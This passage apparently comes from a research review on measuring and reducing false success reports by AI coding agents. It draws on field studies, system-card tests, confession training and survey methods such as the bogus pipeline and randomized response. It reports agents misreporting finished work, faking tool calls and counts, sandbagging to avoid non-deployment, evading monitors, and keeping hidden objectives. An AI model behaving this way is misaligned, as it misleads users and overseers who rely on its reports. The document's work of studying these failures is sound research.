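Comparisons between models are also uncertain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found some overselling in 39.6 percent of SWE-chat sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.4 percent of those with Claude Opus 4.7. But only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7, and developers may have given the two models different work.

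### When developers object

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines developers' reactions to coding agents in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published on GitHub. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent genuine.

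Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 percent of the episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because the database lacked a required column.

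The 22.58 percent is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and comes to about 3,640 episodes. If each occurred in a different session, they would affect less than 18 percent of the 20,574 sessions, and the share is lower if some sessions contained several. The count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

The share of complaints that are about false reports can rise while false reports stay equally common. Suppose 100 sessions produce 40 complaints, nine of them about false reports. If agents then get better at coding and the other 31 complaints fall to nine, the share about false reports rises from 22.5 to 50 percent, although developers still found nine false reports.

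Tang and colleagues report that between February 2025 and April 2026, users complained less often per message, but a growing share of their complaints were about inaccurate self-reporting. This growth may partly reflect a change in how people used agents. Such complaints made up 26.66 percent of all complaints in command-line sessions and 20.36 percent in code-editor sessions, and command-line sessions became more common late in the period. Within each type of session, the increase in share was not statistically significant.

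Tang and colleagues also measured something different from Transluce. An agent that says "tests pass" without running them shows something like success-signaling bias, and Transluce's judge should count the claim, but the developer has nothing to complain about if the tests would have passed. If an agent checks its work as well as it can and the feature still breaks on the developer's machine, the developer may well complain, but the agent has not shown this bias because it did not go beyond its evidence.

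### Short reports and false reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, in a release with 5,851 sessions. All three studies share much of their data, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their findings are also most informative about Anthropic's products, since its coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for 83 percent of the sessions in that release.

They found that a closing report mentions about one action in eleven. The share is low mostly because sessions are long and reports are short. The scoring matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all five handlers" would count as mentioning one edit. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so such a report could cover no more than 7 percent of the actions, however honest it was.

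A second test had a similar result. A language model that saw only the report tried to list the kinds of action in the log, and it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is a good reason not to use the report as a record of the work, but it is not evidence that the report is false.

The share of actions a report left out was also a poor sign of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports from other sessions.

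A short report is misleading when it leaves out something important. An agent that makes 59 tool calls and mentions four of them may have told the user everything that matters. But if one of the other 55 was a failed test and the report says the work is ready, the report misleads the user. The rate of omitted actions hardly distinguishes these two cases, because mentioning the failed test would lower it by less than two percentage points.

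A false report contains a claim that the evidence contradicts. In one session, the agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained only file edits and status checks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims across the whole collection. They used simple rules to match some claims to the log and a language model to judge the rest, and classified 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported.

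The language model then failed a validation check. The researchers coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 55. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the researchers accepted only 36. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185 out of a maximum of 1.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3 percent, although they think the true share is higher because the model mostly erred in the agent's favor. The hand coding does not provide a replacement figure because it covered only the claims that the rules could not settle, about half of the total. Some unsupported claims may also be true. For example, a report of "62 new tests" is unsupported if the log shows a few file edits and no count, but the tests may exist.

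The same study suggests one way that false reports could arise without any preference for success. It compared the order of broad action types, such as reading and editing, in each agent's plan, log and final report. Reports resembled the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to resemble the plan more than the log when agents departed from them. An agent might therefore describe a step as done because it had planned to do it. This is only a possibility, since the comparison ignored what each action did. The researchers also used the plan and the log to calculate both of the measures they correlated, which could have produced some of the relationship.

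### How developers test work summaries

AI developers can set up situations in which a model might misreport success instead of waiting for them to occur. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a test called "code summary honesty." The model receives a transcript of a coding session that contains clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a missing feature. A new user message then asks for a status report or a description of the change. Some of these messages are neutral, and others begin by praising the work. The model fails if it does not volunteer the problems to the user.

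Anthropic took the sessions from earlier training runs, choosing ones in which the original model had misled the user. According to the card, earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than the others. The exact rates appear only in a chart. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the card, puts them at 4.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, which fits the card's description. The card's text discusses Mythos 5, but the result should carry over to Fable 5, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later 5.1 versions indicates that this class consists of the same model in two forms with different safeguards.

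The improvement is probably real, but the way Anthropic selected the sessions may exaggerate it. In the same card, Anthropic warns of this problem in another test. That test uses prompts that had led Claude Opus 4.6 to invent tool results, so Opus 4.6 naturally does worse on it than other models do. If the model that wrote the misleading summaries resembled Sonnet 4.6, the summary test would put Sonnet 4.6 at a similar disadvantage.

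The test also has no matched cases in which the work went well, so it can't detect needless warnings. Anthropic calls its tests of this kind "toy" evaluations and says they are shorter than the sessions where these failures are most likely. It still expects them to predict how models compare in real use.

Another test in the card measures whether models admit to having seen something they shouldn't have. The models solve problems using Anthropic's internal data, with access controls weak enough for answers to leak. Even when instructed to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25 percent of the episodes where it had seen one. Calling the use of leaked information "cheating" made all the Claude models less likely to mention it in their final explanations. Most admitted it when asked directly in a follow-up message.

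Disclosure can also be too weak to be useful. In another test, a program counted missing ages as zero, which distorted the average. Opus 4.8 fixed the error and reported it to the user. Mythos 5 reported that the zeros skewed the result, but called them a "convention" and left them in. A grader who checked only whether the model had mentioned the problem would pass both.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. This finding concerns unrequested actions, and a model that never took one could still exaggerate what it had finished. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

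### How one model can score 5 percent and 75 percent

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did very well on the summary test, but Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 75 percent of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The two models' rates also vary within Anthropic's own card.

| Test | Cases counted | Misleading or missing disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Work summaries (Anthropic) | Sessions with visible failures | 4.6% |
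| Missing references (Anthropic) | Requests that refer to absent material | 18% |
| Leaked answers (Anthropic) | Episodes where the model saw a leak and had instructions to report it | About 25% |
| File reviews (OverclaimBench) | Reviews that the agent did not finish | 75% |

The choice of denominator explains part of the difference. The 75 percent figure covers only the 53 of 100 file reviews that Fable 5 did not finish. Across all 100, about 40 percent of its reports were misleading. That is still far above the summary test's 4.6 percent, which, like the 75 percent figure, counts only cases with something to disclose.

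**Evidence of failure is harder to assemble in the file reviews.** A failed test produces an error message that the agent can repeat, but no single message lists the files the agent never opened. Consistent with this explanation, Zhu and colleagues found almost no false successes after visible failures when the prompt was neutral.

In the summary test, the model is asked directly about the state of the work. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, an agent could put most of its effort into the findings and treat the statement of scope as a formality.

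**In Anthropic's test, the model summarizes work it did not do.** The transcript comes from another training run, although it appears to the model as its own. A model may be better at noticing problems in a finished transcript than at keeping track of them during a long job.

Researchers could separate these explanations by combining the two tests. They could take the logs of Fable 5's unfinished reviews, add Anthropic's request for a status report, and count how often the model fails to disclose that the review is unfinished. A rate near 5 percent would suggest that the request makes the difference, while a rate near 75 percent would point to the difficulty of noticing unread files. Giving the same logs to a different model would show whether it matters that the model is reporting on its own work.

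The field studies differ from both tests in how many chances each agent has to mislead. Anthropic grades one summary per session, while Transluce counts a session if the agent oversells in any message. The release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used has about seven agent messages per session. If an agent had an independent 6 percent chance of overselling in each message, it would do so at least once in about 35 percent of seven-message sessions, close to the rate Transluce found in SWE-chat. A model could therefore mislead users in a third of its sessions even if nearly all of its messages were accurate.

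None of the field studies provides a false success rate, because nobody checked which sessions had failed. The 1.8 percent rate of severe cases covers all sessions, including those with no failure to report. If one session in ten ended in failure and all the severe cases came from those sessions, the severe rate among failures would be 18 percent. To measure the false success rate, researchers would need to draw a random sample of real sessions, check whether the finished work did what the user had asked, and only then read what the agent said about it.

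## Announced lie detection and penalty-free confession

Comparing an agent's reports with records shows how often it misreports success, but not whether different consequences would have changed its reports. Since the 1970s, psychologists have made false answers seem riskier by convincing people that a machine can detect them. AI developers have recently tried the opposite, rewarding models for admitting failures and never penalizing them for the admission.

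### The bogus pipeline

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, started from the premise that nobody wants to be second-guessed by a machine. People who believe a device can measure their feelings have little to gain from a flattering answer, because the device would show that it was false. The researchers used a fake device because no real one existed.

In one experiment, Sigall and Page used a console with a steering wheel that moved a pointer along a scale from −3 to 3. Each participant first answered five harmless questions about films and music on paper, and an accomplice secretly copied her answers. The experimenter then attached electrodes to her forearms and told her that the machine detected tiny muscle movements, which showed how she would turn the wheel before she could distort her reaction.

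The experimenter then ran a sham calibration. He read out the same five questions while the accomplice, now in the next room, moved the needle of a meter to the answers the participant had written down. For one question, he invited her to try to fool the machine. They then compared the readings with her questionnaire, and all of them matched. Finally, the experimenter covered the meter, asked the questions he was really interested in, and had her predict what the machine would show.

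The comparison group used the same wheel, but with the machine switched off and the electrodes hidden. The experimenter described the machine as a computer for analyzing data and asked for honest first reactions. All participants had just seen a man be needlessly rude to a stranger on the phone. On average, the comparison group said they liked him, while the pipeline group said they did not.

In a second experiment, 60 white men rated either "Americans" or Black people on a list of traits. On ordinary rating forms, "honest" averaged −0.27 for Americans and 0.67 for Black people. With the machine, the average rose to 0.60 for Americans and fell to −0.33 for Black people, which suggests that the machine didn't just make people more negative.

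Jones and Sigall thought the machine might have made people tell the truth, but they also considered other explanations. People who are unsure of their feelings might hedge, because it is less embarrassing to admit too much prejudice and have the machine show less than to claim tolerance and have it show prejudice. Hedging does not easily explain why ratings of Americans were kinder. Predicting a bodily reaction may also be a different task from stating an opinion, and people may have done both honestly. Jones and Sigall also did not know whether firmly asking people to be completely candid would have worked just as well.

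### Checking the answers against biology

Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that the bogus pipeline reliably reduced socially desirable answers. Aguinis and Henle (2001), in *Empirical Assessment of the Ethics of the Bogus Pipeline*, give the average effect as 0.40 standard deviations. If the answers follow a normal curve, the average person in the pipeline condition gave a less flattering answer than about 66 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output, as in the original experiments.

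But a less flattering answer is not necessarily more accurate. Studies of smoking offer a better test of accuracy because smoking leaves traces in breath and saliva. Researchers tell participants, often teenagers, that a sample will reveal whether they smoke, and then ask them if they do. Only some researchers analyze the samples, but they all tell participants much the same thing.

Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993), in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking*, combined 30 such comparisons, which included about 6,400 participants in total. The announcement increased admissions of regular smoking by only 0.05 standard deviations overall, but the increase was 0.31 in the six comparisons that used the biological results to exclude nonsmokers and 0.02 in the other 24.

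The difference makes sense because nonsmokers have nothing to admit. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers smoke and the announcement raises the share of smokers who admit it from 60 to 80 percent. Admissions in the whole group then rise only from 6 to 8 in 100. Researchers who test a similar announcement on agents should measure how often the agents falsely report success on tasks they failed, because averaging over all tasks could hide a large effect.

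The six comparisons suggest that the procedure makes answers more truthful, although the biological tests sometimes misclassify people. The six can't show whether the announcement also made nonsmokers confess falsely, because they didn't include nonsmokers. The near-zero effect in the other 24 comparisons is mildly reassuring, since widespread false confessions would have made it larger.

### Deception, disbelief and anxiety

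The procedure requires researchers to lie to participants. In 1973, the psychologist Thomas Ostrom objected that it could coerce people into stressful admissions about themselves and damage their trust in psychologists. Jones and Sigall replied that very few participants had become upset. In *Where there is ignis, there may be fire* (1973), they defended the method as useful in certain settings for reducing socially desirable answers and for studying the emotional side of attitudes.

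Aguinis and Handelsman (1997), in *Ethical Issues in the Use of the Bogus Pipeline*, describe the dispute as one between objecting to lying on principle and weighing its harms against its benefits. Aguinis and Henle then asked 180 potential participants to read descriptions of published bogus pipeline studies. The readers expected some unpleasant emotions but mostly thought the studies were worth doing. This is weak evidence about what the procedure is like for participants, because none of the readers went through it.

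The lie also has to be convincing. In the smoking studies, just describing the test had almost no effect (0.01 across 19 comparisons), while showing a video of it had an effect of 0.22. A live demonstration had the largest effect, 1.16, but that figure comes from a single comparison with 15 people in the pipeline group.

Anxiety could also change the answers. Someone afraid of being caught may confess to more than they did, which would look like greater honesty in a study without records. This is another reason to include people with nothing to confess.

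Researchers now rarely use the bogus pipeline. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments, from 79 papers published between 2017 and 2021, that tried to reduce socially desirable answers. Only three of the papers used the bogus pipeline, and two of those found a significant reduction. In one of the three, Ward and King put sensors on every participant's cheek and wrist but told only one group that the sensors could detect deception. This is a cleaner comparison than the original one because both groups wore the same equipment.

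### A version for AI agents

With an agent, researchers can do something that is impossible with people and ask for the same report twice, with no memory of the first time. They can freeze a finished episode and copy it:

1. Let the agent complete its work and write its closing message. Then delete that message and save everything before it, including the tool results.
2. Establish the verified outcome.
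3. Ask one copy for a report in neutral words. Ask another copy in the same words, but add a notice that someone will compare its claims with the action log and the final state of the system.
4. Block further tool calls, so that the notice can affect only the report.
5. Repeat this several times for each episode, using both successful and failed episodes.

A notice given before an agent starts work could change how carefully it works. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and reports 20 of those failures as successes. With the notice, it works more carefully, fails 20 tasks and reports 10 of them as successes. The number of false successes has halved, but the false success rate, the share of failures reported as successes, is still 50 percent. The remaining failures are also probably on harder tasks, so even a change in the rate might reflect the tasks rather than the agent's candor.

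A monitoring notice can greatly change what agents do without making their reports more honest. *Truthgate* (2026) tested such a notice on coding agents given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. The notice had the largest effect in the data, though the researchers had not planned that comparison as a formal hypothesis. On the original, solvable tasks, one agent passed 29 of 30 with or without the notice. The reports had little room to improve, since the agent had disclosed the cheating in all 46 cheating runs that a person checked.

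The frozen episodes also show whether a notice improves the reports or just makes the agent more cautious. Here are two possible results for 100 successful and 100 failed episodes:

| | Successes reported as successes | Failures reported as successes | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 97 | 40 | 2.13 | −0.81 |
| Notice, more accurate reports | 96 | 12 | 2.93 | −0.29 |
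| Notice, more cautious reports | 80 | 12 | 2.02 | +0.17 |

The false success rate falls from 40 to 12 percent whether the notice makes the agent's reports more accurate or more cautious. The notice makes them more accurate by leading the agent to use evidence that it had ignored. If the reports are more cautious instead, the agent also describes 20 finished tasks as failures.

### True and false notices

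Psychologists had no lie detector, so they had to lie when they told people they were using one. Researchers who freeze an episode already know its verified outcome, so they can truthfully announce a check and then carry it out. The copied agent can't find out whether the check happens, so a false notice should have the same effect on its report as a true one with identical wording. A false notice could still do damage later, if models trained on descriptions of the experiment learn to ignore such notices.

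A false notice is more informative when it describes something researchers can't do, such as detecting every lie from the model's internal activity. A perfect lie detector would expose only claims the agent knew were false, whereas a check against the database would also expose honest mistakes, which gives the agent a reason to recheck its evidence. If the lie-detector notice reduced false reports and the database notice didn't, carelessness would be a less likely cause of those reports. This inference is weaker if the model doubts the lie detector, which it may, since it may know from its training data that no such detector exists.

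Two more controls would help. Some copies should get an irrelevant notice of the same length, such as one saying that the log will be archived, to serve the same purpose as the sensors on Ward and King's comparison group. Others should get a plain request for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that such instructions can prevent many false successes, so a notice of checking must prevent more than the plain request does to show that the threat of exposure matters.

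The notice should also say that every run will be checked, whatever the agent reports. If only claims of success led to a check, the agent could avoid one by reporting failure. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in models' explanations of which factors had mattered. When the audit depended on what the models reported, they more often gave zero weight to factors that had affected the outcome. Audits that did not depend on the report reduced this. The study presents the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

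No published experiment seems to have compared frozen copies of an agent with and without a notice of checking, so it is unknown whether announced checking makes agents' reports of their own performance more accurate. The audit study concerns explanations, and *Truthgate* concerns cheating during the work. Advani suggests that simulated telecom customers discourage false claims of success because they can check the repair, but this is untested. Running the comparison on existing logs would take few resources.

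### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, or a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for this experiment as well as for foils.

Suppose an agent reports 50 percent of its failures as successes when it expects no check, and 10 percent when it expects one. If it recognizes four out of five laboratory episodes as tests and therefore expects a check, it will report 18 percent of its failures as successes when no check is announced (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50). Announcing a check would then lower the rate by 8 percentage points in the laboratory, but by 40 in real use. A small effect in the laboratory could therefore mean that the agent reports honestly regardless of checks, or that it already expected to be checked.

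Recognizing a test won't necessarily make a model more honest, either. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues showing that models give more socially desirable questionnaire answers when they can infer that someone is assessing them. This tendency could lead a model to admit failure in a test of honesty but claim success in what looks like a test of ability. In the METR investigation mentioned earlier, some agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts faked tool calls, which suggests that scrutiny can also encourage deception.

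Recent models can often tell tests from real use, as Anthropic's findings on Claude Sonnet 5 suggest. Researchers can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but finding none is becoming less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. These tests don't show that it would do so without instruction, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

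Asking the model how it would behave when nobody is checking is unlikely to help. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models (three of them both with and without reasoning) to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well (0.28). They also predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So even a model trying to answer honestly may underestimate how often it misreports.

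Freezing episodes from real jobs is a better solution. OpenAI has shown that developers can use real work at scale by basing a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. The request for a report would still have to look like something a user might write. The notice could also reveal the test, though this would be less likely if checking were routine. OpenAI already monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its public products for signs of misalignment, so a model could reasonably expect some scrutiny during ordinary work.

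### Removing the penalty for admitting failure

Models can admit to a false statement once the pressure to lie is removed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressured models to lie about things they otherwise appeared to believe. It then took them out of their role and asked whether their previous answer had been true. Excluding cases where the model had been evasive, the replies agreed with the benchmark's own labels 83.6 percent of the time. That figure includes honest answers, so it isn't the share of lies that models admitted. The lies also weren't about work the models had finished.

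OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to make such admissions. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and the model gradually learns to produce answers that score well. If one score covers correctness, helpfulness, style and honesty, an answer that hides a failure may score better than one that admits it.

OpenAI's solution was to give honesty a separate output and a separate score. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered a user, a system message asked it for a confession, which had to contain:

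- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether it had followed each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls

A second model graded the confession on the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of uncertainties. This grade never affected the score for the main answer. If the first model had cheated to get a high score, it could keep that score and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

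One user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard and it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement. The user would still have received the false counts, because a confession does not correct the answer and helps only if someone asks for it and reads it.

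Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to report a specific failed objective instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its confessions were mostly correct before training and changed little.

Results on one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to get worse. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the limit. That confession is adequate for someone who only wants to know whether the answers are correct, but it omits the motive, which matters most to someone checking for hidden motives.

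### Why 4.4 percent is not a false success rate

Across OpenAI's tests, which it designed to provoke misbehavior, the model failed to comply and then did not confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all responses, including those where the model complied and had nothing to confess. A false success rate counts only failures. To convert one into something like the other, divide 4.4 percent by the share of responses that did not comply:

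| Responses that did not comply | Of these, failures that the model did not confess |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 5% |

The same average could therefore come from a model that confesses nearly all of its failures or from one that hides almost half of them. The true figure also varied between tests, so a single division gives only a rough estimate.

For the AppWorld agents that Advani analyzed, false successes made up 75.8 percent of failures and 57.7 percent of all 2,468 runs with a recorded status. The second figure is the one to compare with OpenAI's 4.4 percent. The gap is still very large, but the agents used much older models and the tasks were different.

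The two measures also concern different statements, since a false success appears in the report the user reads, while OpenAI's measure is based on a confession that most users would never see. In the chef example, the answer misreports its own word counts, but OpenAI counts the case as a success for the method because the model confessed. Failing to comply with an instruction also differs from failing a task, because an agent can follow every instruction and still produce a program that doesn't work.

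### When the model does not know that it failed

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realized that it had made a mistake. This makes deliberate concealment less of a concern, but it limits how many false reports of success confessions can expose.

In the case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent added database tables and told the user they would now exist. The agent may well have believed this. If so, removing the penalty for admitting failure would not have changed its report, because it was unaware of any failure. It needed to restart the server and look at the error. In signal-detection terms, a penalty-free confession can correct a criterion that is too biased toward reporting success, but it can't supply evidence the agent never collected. It might still improve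 sensitivity somewhat, since going through the instructions one at a time could lead the model to notice errors it had overlooked.

It is also hard to verify that a missed confession was due to confusion, because a model that hid a failure well would leave much the same transcript as one that never noticed it. Confusion is a plausible explanation on tasks such as counting words, but it is harder to establish when the model had something to gain from the mistake.

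### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a much simpler kind of training. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two short conversations from each, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, including the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so they were deliberately teaching the model to make some mistakes.

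They then gave the model much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, and instructed it to pursue an objective and keep it secret while appearing to help a user. For example, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive, or share the user's location with an outsider. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

The original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one and falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of the control runs, where it had no secret objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task. Questions about whether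 the model was causing harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden goals.

Practice in admitting wrong answers to school questions carried over impressively to secrets that the model was told to keep. But the secret was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues point out that the method reveals what the model was told to do, whether or not the model did it. The model completed its secret objective in 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task, and its confession does not show which runs those were.

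An agent reporting on its own work has a harder question to answer, because it must judge from the tool results whether it succeeded. The training examples are closer to that question than the tests were. Researchers could show the original and fine-tuned models frozen episodes, including the closing messages, and ask whether each message was true. If the fine-tuned model admitted more of the false successes without denying true ones, the training would have improved reports of performance as well as confessions of secrets.

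### Is honesty the easiest strategy?

Confession training depends on a judge, and models can learn to deceive judges. Barak and colleagues argue that models will usually confess honestly anyway because honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10 percent chance of writing a correct solution and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. But once it has cheated, it can show exactly how it did so. If the judge accepts that explanation more than half the time, confessing earns more on average than a denial that works half the time.

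OpenAI tested the idea by having a weak model judge both the main answers and the confessions. The tasks had word limits for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. As training went on, the main answers scored higher with the judge but lower with a stronger evaluator, because the model had learned tricks such as adding false counts. The confessions, however, became more accurate, until the model confessed in nearly 100 percent of the cases where it had failed.

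This is evidence for the argument, since a model that deceived the judge in one output could have done so in the other. But the task was favorable to the method, because a judge that can't reliably check every sentence may still be able to count one sentence once the confession points it out. Critics of the method accept that it may work for such blatant cases but object that other failures are much harder to verify. If a model reports that nothing went wrong, or mentions only something trivial, the judge has to search the whole answer for problems, which is as hard as grading it without a confession.

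Suppose a model has subtly tampered with its results. The judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing this by itself. If the model confesses, there is a 5 percent chance that the judge misunderstands the explanation and marks the confession as wrong. If an accepted confession scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, hiding the tampering earns 0.999 on average and admitting it earns 0.95, so honesty is the worse strategy.

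A bonus for admitting something serious could reverse this. In the example, just over 5 percent of the full score would be enough. But if the judge understood only one in five explanations, the bonus would have to be about four times the full score, and the model might invent misconduct to earn it. Barak has described other remedies, including a heavy penalty for failing to report tampering and a judge that can use more computation than the model it is judging. These would help most if the judge could detect the omission.

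A deeper version of the objection is that training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so it could teach a model to write what a reader would find convincing instead of what happened. The two are usually the same and differ only where the judge is reliably wrong. Defenders reply that a model can't predict exactly where that is, so telling the truth is safer. Developers can also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting them, even if an ordinary judge would have missed them. That helps only if the model also reports cheating that nobody planted, and a model that recognized the planted cases might confess only to those.

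The argument for honesty in reports of success is strongest where the evidence is easy to check, as when an agent reports opening 180 of 221 files and a judge can confirm this from the log. The argument is weakest when a program passes its tests but fails in a way that only the agent has noticed. The weak-judge experiment could test this by planting failures that range from obvious to nearly invisible to the judge, while leaving clear evidence of each in the agent's context. If honesty is easiest only when the judge can verify it, confessions should become less common as the failures become harder for the judge to see.

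## Randomized response and list experiments

Even when a model can confess without penalty, whoever asked can see its admission. Indirect questioning hides the admission by adding noise to each answer, or merging it with answers to other questions, so that nobody can tell what a particular respondent said about the sensitive topic. Researchers can still estimate how common the behavior is in the group because they know how the noise works.

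### Warner's spinner

Warner proposed the original method in *Randomized Response* (1965). In a survey about tax evasion, for example, each respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. It points to "I have evaded taxes" with probability p, and otherwise to "I have never evaded taxes." The respondent says only whether the selected statement is true.

If π is the share of people who have evaded taxes and everyone follows the instructions, the share who say "yes" is:

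λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Researchers observe λ and chose p themselves, so they can solve for π:

π = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.8 and 20 percent of people have evaded taxes. Evaders who get the first statement make up 16 percent of the sample (0.8 × 0.2), and honest taxpayers who get the second make up another 16 percent (0.2 × 0.8). Both groups answer "yes", so λ, the share of "yes" answers, is 0.32, and the formula recovers the true share of evaders: (0.32 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.20. A "yes" raises the chance that someone is an evader from 20 to 50 percent but doesn't prove it. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects people better, but at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information about evasion.

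The noise makes the estimate less precise. The estimate's variance is λ(1 − λ)/(n(2p − 1)²), which is 0.604/n here, compared with 0.16/n for truthful answers to a direct question. The method therefore needs about 3.8 times as many respondents to be equally precise.

That comparison assumes that people would answer the direct question truthfully. If half of the evaders would deny it, the direct estimate would be near 10 percent however many people the researchers ask. The spinner then has the smaller expected squared error in any sample of more than about 50 people. Weak protection may not make people answer honestly, though, and strong protection makes the estimate less precise. In one of Warner's examples, with 1,000 respondents, some of whom would answer a direct question falsely, the spinner's squared error is about a fifth of the direct question's when p is 0.9, but more than three times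 as large as the direct question's when p is 0.6.

### Forced answers and the crosswise model

Later versions changed the instructions. In one, described by Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2010) in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, respondents roll two dice. They answer truthfully if the total is 5 to 10, say "yes" if it is 2, 3 or 4, and say "no" if it is 11 or 12. Respondents are asked for the truth three times in four, so the tax example needs only 2.4 times as many respondents as it would if people answered a direct question truthfully. But an honest taxpayer who rolls a 3 has to say "yes" when asked about tax evasion, and some people refuse. If enough of them say "no" regardless of the dice, the estimate can fall below zero.

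The crosswise model avoids forced answers. As *More than random responding* explains, respondents see two statements together, such as "I have consumed cocaine" and "I was born in November or December." They say either that both or neither are true, or that exactly one is. Neither answer is incriminating. Researchers know from birth statistics the share of people for whom the second statement is true. If p is that share and λ is the share of "both or neither" answers, Warner's formula applies unchanged.

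In this design, careless answers can look like candor. If a share r of respondents choose at random and the true rate is π, the estimate becomes (1 − r)π + r/2, which is closer to 50 percent than the true rate is. With a true rate of 5 percent and one careless respondent in ten, the estimate is 9.5 percent. According to *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024), researchers consider the crosswise model more prone to random answering than other randomized response designs.

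### Checking the methods against the truth

Most evaluations of indirect questioning ask some people directly and others indirectly, and favor whichever method finds more of the undesirable behavior. This comparison is unreliable because a few random answers can nearly double an estimate even if no one answers more honestly.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, used a stricter test. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them a chance to cheat at dice for a $2 bonus. Some predicted a roll privately, so the researchers could only estimate how many had cheated by comparing the share who claimed to win with the one in six expected by chance. Others had to roll a six to win, and the software recorded the result. The survey then asked participants whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by one of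 three indirect methods.

Neither forced responses nor another variant of randomized response reduced misreporting. The crosswise model raised the estimated rate of cheating among people who had cheated, as it should, but also among people who had not. No indirect method did better overall than asking directly.

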